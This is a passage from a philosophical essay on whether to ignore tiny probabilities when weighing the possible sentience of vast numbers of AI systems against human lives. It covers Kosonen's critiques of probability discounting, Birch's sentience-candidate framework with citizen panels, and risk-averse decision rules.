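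Raising the threshold means ignoring risks that sensible people take seriously. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, estimates that crossing a road without looking both ways carries about an eight in a million risk of serious injury. That is well below Buffon's threshold, but people are right to look. Lewis argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place for risks of one in a million or more. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, refuses to set a numerical threshold.

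Nicholas Smith defended a weaker rule in 2014. He holds that in any gamble there is some probability below which people *need not* consider the outcomes, and that this threshold can differ from one decision to the next. He argues that people can't be rationally required to be infinitely precise, so if they may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore those with probabilities close enough to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this permission doesn't solve the St. Petersburg paradox, because it still allows people to pay a fortune to play. In the AI case, if one in 100 million is below the threshold for that decision, Smith's rule would permit either saving the 5,000 people or sacrificing them.

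### Naive, state and tail discounting

Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to say what they are probabilities of. Kosonen examines several ways of discounting small probabilities and finds a fault in each.

Naive discounting ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add to one, and then maximizes expected value. This violates dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose we could protect the trillion systems without giving anything up. Protecting them would be no worse than doing nothing if they feel nothing and far better if they are sentient, yet a naive discounter who uses Buffon's threshold must rate the two options as equally good.

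An obvious repair is to use the ignored outcomes as tiebreakers, but Kosonen shows that this fails in a more complicated case. She sets the threshold at 3% to make the arithmetic easy:

| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B pays $100 instead of $10 in one state and the same as A in every other state, so dominance favours B. But the chance of winning $100 is only 1% with A and 2% with B, so the discounter ignores that prize in both. That leaves A with a 50% chance of $10, which becomes 50/99 after rescaling and is worth about $5.05. B has a 49% chance of $10, which becomes 49/98 and is worth $5, so the discounter prefers A.

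State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. It treats states as the same if they lead to equally good results under each option. In the table, the discounter ignores states 2 and 3, the two options tie, and the tiebreaker favours B. However, comparing options two at a time in this way can lead to cyclic preferences. Kosonen's example uses a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2%:

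- Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Option B always pays $10.
- Option C pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and otherwise $1.

The discounter ranks A above B, because A's 2% chance of $1,000 just reaches the threshold and is worth $20, more than B's $10. The discounter ranks B above C, because ignoring C's 1% chance of $1,000 leaves only $1 to compare with B's $10. But the discounter also ranks C above A. These two options pay the same on a 1 and different amounts on a 2, so 1 and 2 count as separate states with a probability of 1% each. The discounter ignores both states and compares $1 from C with nothing from A.

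Dividing up the states once for all three options removes the loop, but then whether A is better than B depends on whether C is available. Comparing each option with doing nothing brings back the violation of dominance.

Tail discounting ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, proposes a similar method that replaces the most extreme values with less extreme ones. Kosonen finds tail discounting more plausible than the other versions because it respects dominance and doesn't depend on how finely people describe the outcomes. Its main fault is that it allows money pumps, in which someone makes a series of choices that each look good to them but ends up paying for something they could have kept for free.

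Suppose a donor ignores probabilities below one in a million and plans to save 1,000 people next year. Before then, a laboratory will test a theory of consciousness, with a one-in-1,000 chance of confirming it. If the theory is confirmed, there will be a one-in-10,000 chance that a trillion AI systems are sentient, and the donor could protect them instead. Today, the chance that switching would help any sentient system is one in 10 million, so she ignores it and prefers to save the people whatever the laboratory finds. But she knows that a confirmation would raise the chance to one in 10,000 and that she would then switch. She will therefore pay a fee today to prevent herself from switching, although she could carry out the same plan for free by choosing not to switch.

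Fanatics will make similar mistakes with St. Petersburg gambles, so money pumps don't show that fanaticism is the better view. But the donor's case requires only new evidence about consciousness, not an infinite gamble. Kosonen discusses resolute choice as one solution, which here would mean sticking to the original plan. The donor would then have to ignore a probability a hundred times her threshold.

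Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of discounting leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to cyclic preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help. Kosonen concludes that these problems undermine discounting as a theory of rational choice, though she also thinks every approach to tiny probabilities has implausible implications.

### Dividing risks and adding them up

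Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an AI system is sentient, and someone ignores probabilities below one in a million. The chance of sentience is a thousand times the threshold. But the system could be sentient in many ways, depending on which theory of consciousness is true and on what the system feels. If we divide sentience into 10,000 equally likely versions, each has a probability of one in 10 million. A naive discounter would ignore them all and treat the system as if it certainly felt nothing.

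Counting equally good outcomes as one outcome solves this only if many of the versions involve exactly the same amount of welfare. Tail discounting does better, because ignoring the best one-in-a-million slice of the possibilities would remove only ten of the 10,000 versions. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum essay that defends Monton, suggests grouping outcomes of similar size before discounting, but concedes that this fails for a gamble with two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times as large as the last. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that people who ignore improbable states can never avoid this dependence on how they divide up the possibilities.

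Small risks can also add up. If a million developers each ignore an independent one-in-10-million risk of creating a system that suffers, the chance that at least one creates such a system is 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid that many defence systems could try to stop, each with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, even though together they could almost certainly have stopped it.

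Monton responds by evaluating repeated decisions together, which works well for one person. A driver can ignore the risk of a single mile without a seatbelt, but the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about one in 100, which is a good reason to always wear a seatbelt. It is less clear why a developer should add her own risk to those of strangers. Kosonen points out that whether an operator should try to stop the asteroid would then depend on how many other operators there were, even if they were far away and she could not influence them.

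The 9.5% figure also depends on the risks being independent. If the uncertainty is shared, the probability stays at one in 10 million however many developers there are. Accumulation is therefore a good reason not to ignore risks that vary from one design to another, but a weak one when the uncertainty is shared.

### Which probability to test

A threshold for AI could apply to the probability that a particular system is sentient, that any AI is sentient, or that a particular act will make a difference to a sentient system. These probabilities can differ greatly.

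If the trillion systems' chances of sentience are independent, someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each system would ignore all of them, even though it is almost certain that about 10,000 are sentient. Kosonen's *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021) describes the general problem that discounting small probabilities for each individual may give a different result from discounting them for the whole population. Her thesis gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any given person, but it will probably hit somebody.

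Applying the threshold to the probability that *any* AI is sentient avoids this mistake but includes too many systems. Even a 25% chance that some advanced AI is sentient would be no reason to worry about a spam filter.

The probability of making a difference is often much lower than the probability of sentience. Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long give the example of a being with a one-in-40 chance of mattering morally and an act with a one-in-40 chance of harming it if it does. The combined chance is one in 1,600, so someone who ignores probabilities below one in 1,000 could ignore the harm. That seems reasonable for a single act, but if everyone reasoned this way about, say, complaining to an AI company, the result could be the same as with the asteroid.

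It seems best to apply the threshold to the probability that a whole policy would help at least one sentient system. This would count the 10,000 sentient systems in the separate case, exclude the spam filter, and leave the probability at one in 100 million in the shared case. It would not resolve Kosonen's worry about strangers, because someone still has to decide whose actions belong to the policy.

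Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, like those in a lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Shared doubt about AI sentience is the second kind. Rounding down may be easier to justify for such credences, because a credence of one in 100 million usually means little more than "almost certainly not", while a lottery's odds can be exact.

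### How likely AI sentience is

Sebo and Long argue that people should give some moral consideration to any being with at least a one-in-1,000 chance of being conscious, because we already accept a duty to consider risks of this size. Drunk driving is usually wrong because it might cause an accident, and a one-in-1,000 chance that a particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the planet would be a serious reason not to switch it on. They think the right threshold is lower, perhaps one in 10,000 or less, but chose one in 1,000 to be generous to sceptics. They suggest that the weight given to a being above the threshold could still depend on how likely it is to be conscious.

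They also argue that some AI systems will pass this threshold by 2030. Even with deliberately sceptical assumptions, including a very high chance that consciousness depends on biology, their model gives a probability of about one in 1,000. Long, Sebo and colleagues later argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious, robustly agentic or both in the near future.

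More recent estimates are much higher than one in 1,000. In a survey of 582 AI researchers published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that the median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024, a 25% chance by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. In 2026, Rethink Priorities published the first results of its Digital Consciousness Model, which combines evidence from competing views of consciousness. Rethink Priorities found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and was far stronger against much simpler systems.

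These estimates are about consciousness, not sentience. If the chance of sentience were a tenth as high, 25% would become 2.5%, which is still 250 times Buffon's threshold. The survey's figures are also for the existence of at least one such system, so the probability for a given product could be much lower.

Kosonen similarly argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who ignore small probabilities should still give great weight to future generations. In her thesis work, she adds that it would be overconfident to treat the chance of digital minds as negligible, and that including them greatly increases the expected number of future lives.

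Discounting therefore does little to stop advanced AI systems from outweighing humans. If a trillion systems each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient systems is a billion. That probability is above Buffon's threshold, so the systems would still count, and under expected-value theory they would outweigh 5,000 people by a factor of 200,000. Someone who rejects this conclusion must object to large numbers outweighing people at modest probabilities, which is different from the fanaticism objection.

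The original objection still applies to very simple programs, whose chance of sentience may well be one in 100 million or less and which people could run in enormous numbers. It also applies to plans that would help digital minds only after a long series of unlikely events. In these cases the choice of threshold matters, and Buffon and Monton would often disagree about whether to ignore the probability.

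## Judging proportionality instead of calculating

Expected-value theory and probability thresholds both need a number for the chance that a system is sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes a way for governments and other organisations to decide without that number. Experts first judge whether the evidence makes a system's sentience a realistic possibility. A panel of ordinary citizens then judges which precautions would be proportionate to the risk that the system suffers.

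### Sentience candidates

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. For a system to be a sentience candidate, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policies that affect the system. The evidence must also be rich enough to identify what might harm the system and to design and assess precautions. A system that falls short is an investigation priority if more research could plausibly make it a candidate and people already affect it in ways that might then call for precautions.

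For animals, Birch describes five positions that he thinks all scientists should take seriously, even though they disagree about which is right. On the most restrictive, sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates. On the most inclusive, any animal could be sentient if it has a working midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex in an insect's brain. Birch sets aside views outside this range, including the view that a spinal cord can feel pain without a brain. He is confident enough that these views are false to ignore them when people have grave decisions to make, though he doesn't claim to be certain. Courts do something similar when they let surgeons take organs from brain-dead donors without hearing arguments that all living tissue can feel.

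Under this scheme, adult insects are candidates, nematodes are investigation priorities, and single-celled organisms are neither. Birch therefore excludes the microbes in Pascal's bugging but not the insects in the rebugnant conclusion.

The second condition excludes systems when we have little idea what would put their welfare at risk. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that an omnipotent God would not be a sentience candidate for this reason. The same goes for a simple program that could suffer only on some exotic theory, if nothing in the theory indicates what would make it suffer.

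### Birch's reasons for not calculating

Birch never presents this as an answer to fanaticism. Neither Pascal nor fanaticism appears in the chapters that set out his framework or in the book's index, and he didn't bring them up when he discussed the book with 80,000 Hours in 2024. He comes closest when he remarks that there are too many "possible-but-very-low-probability theories" of sentience, and their practical implications are so diverse that they would derail any discussion that admitted them.

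On the podcast, he gave the example of someone who says never to use antibacterial soap on a Tuesday, because it causes bacteria unbearable pain, but that Wednesdays are fine. We can't prove this person wrong about bacteria, but they have offered no evidence for preferring Wednesdays. Critics of Pascal's wager similarly argue that there are many possible gods, who might reward opposite choices.

This is a good reason to exclude such theories when a panel has only a few days to decide. It is a weaker reply to an expected-value theorist, because the theories need not cancel out. If someone thinks running a simple program is even slightly more likely to hurt it than to please it, running enough copies will produce an enormous expected harm.

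Birch disagrees more directly with Sebo about where to begin. Sebo counts microbes because nobody can rule out that they are sentient. Birch says that being unable to rule something out is "too low a bar", since we understand sentience so poorly that everything would clear it. He asks instead for positive evidence, but the evidence need not make sentience likely.

Birch also has objections to calculation that don't depend on small probabilities. One is that people have no common measure for the values at stake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. A moratorium could prevent terrible suffering in a new kind of being, but it could also cost humans large economic gains, and Birch sees no neutral way to weigh one against the other. Some of his colleagues at the London School of Economics would use the WELLBY,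 a year of life adjusted for wellbeing. Birch replies that choosing this measure assumes a contested view of what matters. The WELLBY also relies heavily on questionnaires that animals can't fill in, and nobody knows whether a dog's WELLBY should count as much as a human's.

Birch also rejects a single numerical standard for how far a precaution must reduce a risk. Any such number would be arbitrary, he argues, and people don't agree on precise probabilities of sentience. He suggests that experts use standard phrases tied to ranges of probability and say how confident they are. On the scale that British government analysts use, "realistic possibility" starts at 40%, which he considers too demanding.

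These objections would apply just as well to a being with a 50% chance of sentience. Birch would still let experts show a panel the results of a cost-benefit analysis, as long as the values and probabilities built into it don't settle the decision without scrutiny.

### The four tests

Birch thinks every reasonable moral view accepts a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, and the framework rests on this duty. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the people responsible fail to take proportionate precautions. It is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate.

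This duty is much narrower than the utilitarian one. It concerns suffering that people cause, so it doesn't require anyone to replace humans with a larger population of happy ants or happy software.

Birch would give decisions about proportionality to a random sample of at least 150 citizens, who would hear from experts together and deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. The panel could add members to speak for animals or AI systems. Its recommendations would normally go to elected representatives, who could accept, amend or reject them. The panel would apply four tests to each proposed precaution:

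- **Permissibility in principle.** The precaution must be compatible with the panel's shared values and with human rights law. Birch excludes anything that violates an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured or enslaved.
- **Adequacy.** The precaution must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible option can do that, it must reduce the risk as much as any of them can.
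- **Reasonable necessity.** The precaution must not impose more harm or cost than is reasonably necessary to be adequate. In 2018 the European Union banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies, but not all synthetic pesticides, because a wider ban seemed excessive for that particular threat.
- **Consistency.** The panel must be able to reconcile the precaution with how society treats comparable risks, including any new risk that the precaution creates. It may break with past practice if it has good reasons.

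The first test limits sacrifice in a way that expected-value theory does not. A panel could not approve torturing 5,000 people to protect AI systems, even if there were a trillion systems and they were certainly sentient. The test treats *letting* 5,000 people come to harm differently. Birch says, for instance, that restricting research doesn't violate anyone's right to life, even if it foreseeably prevents medical breakthroughs. A panel could still reject such a policy as contrary to its moral values, but the legal part of the test would not rule it out.

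### Is this probability discounting under another name?

In one respect, Birch's approach does amount to ignoring small probabilities. A trillion AI systems that fail to qualify as sentience candidates have no claim to precautions, just as they would have no weight for someone who ignored probabilities below one in 10,000. Requiring a "realistic possibility" of sentience also sets some minimum probability, even if Birch won't say what it is.

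But two systems can be equally likely to be sentient and still fall on opposite sides of Birch's line between sentience candidates and investigation priorities. He classes crabs as candidates but one suborder of shrimps as investigation priorities, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some animals in the second category may be just as sentient but less studied. Someone who discounted by probability alone and gave each group a 20% chance of sentience would have no reason to treat them differently.

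Birch also avoids some of the technical problems with discounting. Dividing the possibility of sentience into 10,000 unlikely versions would not justify ignoring it, because he assesses broad families of theories rather than each version separately. And since he is mainly concerned with public policy, a million developers can't each dismiss their small contribution to a large total risk.

This leaves his approach vague. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why theories that locate sentience in the midbrain count as credible while claims about plants count as mere speculation. As a possible fix, they suggest calling a species a candidate if, say, more than 20% of academics in relevant fields have a credence above 20% that it is sentient. That would make the line clearer, but it would also turn the filter into a numerical threshold, one far higher than Buffon's.

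Becoming a sentience candidate in Birch's framework has less dramatic consequences than crossing the probability threshold does under discounting. A system that crosses a discounter's threshold suddenly counts in proportion to its numbers, whereas Birch requires people to discuss a system once it becomes a candidate. He imagines scientists finding enough evidence to make microscopic dust mites candidates, and says we might still decide that nothing we could do for them would pass the proportionality tests.

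### A language model with a billion copies

A large language model's statements about its feelings would not make it a candidate. Developers train these models on human writing and often instruct them to play a helpful assistant, so the models can imitate a person with feelings whether or not they have any. Birch calls this the gaming problem. He would discount any sign of sentience that a system or its designers may have learned to produce because people treat it as a sign.

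Birch would look instead for what he calls deep computational markers, features inside the system that theories of consciousness treat as important. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to a mechanism that broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. If researchers found that a language model had learned to recreate such a workspace without being designed to, Birch would treat the model as a sentience candidate. He told 80,000 Hours that the models of 2023 were not candidates, but that it was becoming more credible that models imitate people so well by reproducing some of the underlying mechanisms.

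I doubt a workspace alone would satisfy his second condition. It would be some evidence that the model was conscious, but it would not show which of its states, if any, felt bad. A panel could hardly design precautions without some idea of whether the model minded long conversations, abusive users or being switched off.

Suppose researchers overcame this difficulty for a model running as a billion copies. A panel might then consider shutting down every copy, restricting the uses most likely to cause suffering, or licensing the company that runs it. A shutdown would remove the risk to the model, but it would fail the third test if restrictions could reduce the risk to an acceptable level while sacrificing much less. To pass the consistency test, the panel would also have to explain why the model deserved more protection than bees or farmed fish, if the evidence for sentience was stronger in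 those animals.

Birch's procedure gives the number of copies no fixed role. One panel might decide that with a billion copies even a small remaining risk was unacceptable, and recommend drastic restrictions, while another might give the number hardly any weight. The procedure therefore doesn't require panels to let large numbers override human interests, but it allows them to, provided they respect absolute rights.

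Birch wants regulators to act before such a model exists. Under his run-ahead principle, regulation should always be stricter than the risks of current technology would justify, because technology moves faster than policy. He proposes licences and codes of practice for companies that try to create sentience candidates or whose work creates "even a small risk" of doing so. This brings smaller probabilities back into consideration, but they lead to a licensing requirement rather than the sacrifice of 5,000 people, and only "credible" future developments count.

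### Who decides what is proportionate?

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that almost everything depends on what counts as proportionate, which Birch leaves "undertheorized" and for a committee to decide. No ordinary panel would think it proportionate to demolish London to save the huge numbers of insects and other animals that die there each year. The two critics ask why not, since London has far more animals than people.

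Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a panel on which each species has seats in proportion to its probability of sentience multiplied by its degree of sentience and its population. On their earlier figures, insects would have about a hundred representatives for every human one, and the panel might well vote to demolish London. The expected-value formula uses the same multiplication to decide what to do, whereas here it determines who votes. They find nothing in Birch's principles that clearly justifies giving humans a larger share of the seats.

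Birch answers in part that his panel is meant to represent the values of a human society, including whatever concern its members have for other beings. He accepts that a panel might decline to add anyone to speak for animals or AI systems. But he argues that the public can have confidence in the result only if the choice to expand our moral concern comes from us.

That is a reasonable defence of the panel's legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the panel will be right. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a more radical version of Birch who accepts all his principles about precaution, expects human panels to violate them, and would therefore give human interests much less priority. To answer this argument, Birch would need to explain why saving people is proportionate even when saving insects has the higher expected value, and the four tests don't explain that.

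The principle "err on the side of caution" is not enough to judge whether a precaution is proportionate. If a runaway trolley will hit either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, neither choice is obviously the cautious one. People who worry most about restricting human freedom could also call it cautious to demand strong evidence of suffering before accepting any restrictions.

Responding to an earlier article by Birch on animal sentience, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2017) argued in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* that precaution and calculation are compatible. He held that expected welfare is the best justification for precautions, and that we should be more cautious where the benefits are high compared with the costs.

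Birch's opening example fits this view well. Kate Bainbridge's doctors presumed she was unconscious after a brain illness, and she later described how painful and frightening their treatment had been. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that even a small chance of such suffering would have outweighed the downsides of sedating her, so expected value was enough to justify the precaution. A distinctively precautionary rule would sometimes demand more, such as giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, an expected loss of only 5. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it unclear whether Birch wants such a rule.

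Ng's justification also brings back the original problem. If precautions are worth taking whenever they increase expected welfare, protecting the trillion systems again takes priority over protecting 5,000 people. Birch can accept that a utilitarian citizen will judge proportionality this way, but he objects to making everyone else do so.

### Different kinds of risk aversion

Citizens asked what risk is acceptable will draw on their attitudes to risk, which can support opposite policies. Żuradzki, a philosopher at Jagiellonian University, argues in *The varieties of precaution* (2026) that Birch should distinguish more clearly between competing forms of risk aversion because they lead to different policies.

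Hayley Clatterbuck and Bob Fischer analyse three attitudes to risk in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2025). Some people most want to avoid the worst outcomes, some want to be confident that their efforts will make a difference, and others are reluctant to rely on probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Their approach falls between expected-value theory and Birch's panels. It keeps the probabilities and the numbers of beings, but a person's attitude to risk changes how much each possibility counts.

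In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak defends the first attitude for climate policy. She would give worse outcomes more weight while still giving better ones some. This often leads to the same policies as a precautionary principle, but it takes the downsides of precaution into account. Her method starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by an adjusted probability of getting it. The squaring rule from the discussion of Wilkinson is one version of this method.

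In the case of the trillion systems, much depends on what the person is cautious about. Suppose there is a one-in-100-million chance that all the systems are sentient, and otherwise none are. If we save the 5,000 people, the worst outcome is that a trillion sentient systems are harmed, and the chance of avoiding it is 1 − 10^-8. The cautious rule squares this chance, which gives about 1 − 2 × 10^-8, so the risk counts as 20,000 harmed systems instead of 10,000. Protecting the systems harms 5,000 people for certain, and that number stays the same under the cautious rule, so caution about the worst outcome strengthens the case for the systems. It can even reverse a decision. If the chance of sentience is one in 300 million, expected-value theory favours the people, but the cautious rule favours the systems.

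Someone who wants to make a difference applies the same rule to the good that each option does. The trillion systems again count for only a ten-thousandth of one being, so this person saves the people.

Reluctance to rely on uncertain probabilities usually favors the same choice. Rethink Priorities notes that the probabilities of sentience for the most abundant wild animals are both fairly low and vague, and this is at least as true of simple AI systems. If the chance that a system is sentient could be anywhere from one in ten billion to one in a million, the expected number of sentient systems ranges from 100 to a million. Someone who judged each rescue by its lowest expected benefit would save the 5,000 people.

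Caution about making a difference is the most natural way to express the objection to fanaticism. But someone who applies it by squaring probabilities is still a fanatic, and squaring gives little protection at more realistic probabilities. It turns a one-in-1,000 chance of sentience into one in a million, so a trillion systems would still count as a million beings.

Its verdicts also depend on which option counts as doing nothing. Suppose the systems already have protection, and the question is whether to withdraw it to save the 5,000 people. Withdrawing it would certainly save the people, but it would carry a one-in-100-million chance of harming a trillion sentient systems, which the squared rule counts as a loss of 20,000. Someone following the rule would therefore keep the protection, even though they would not have granted it in the first place.
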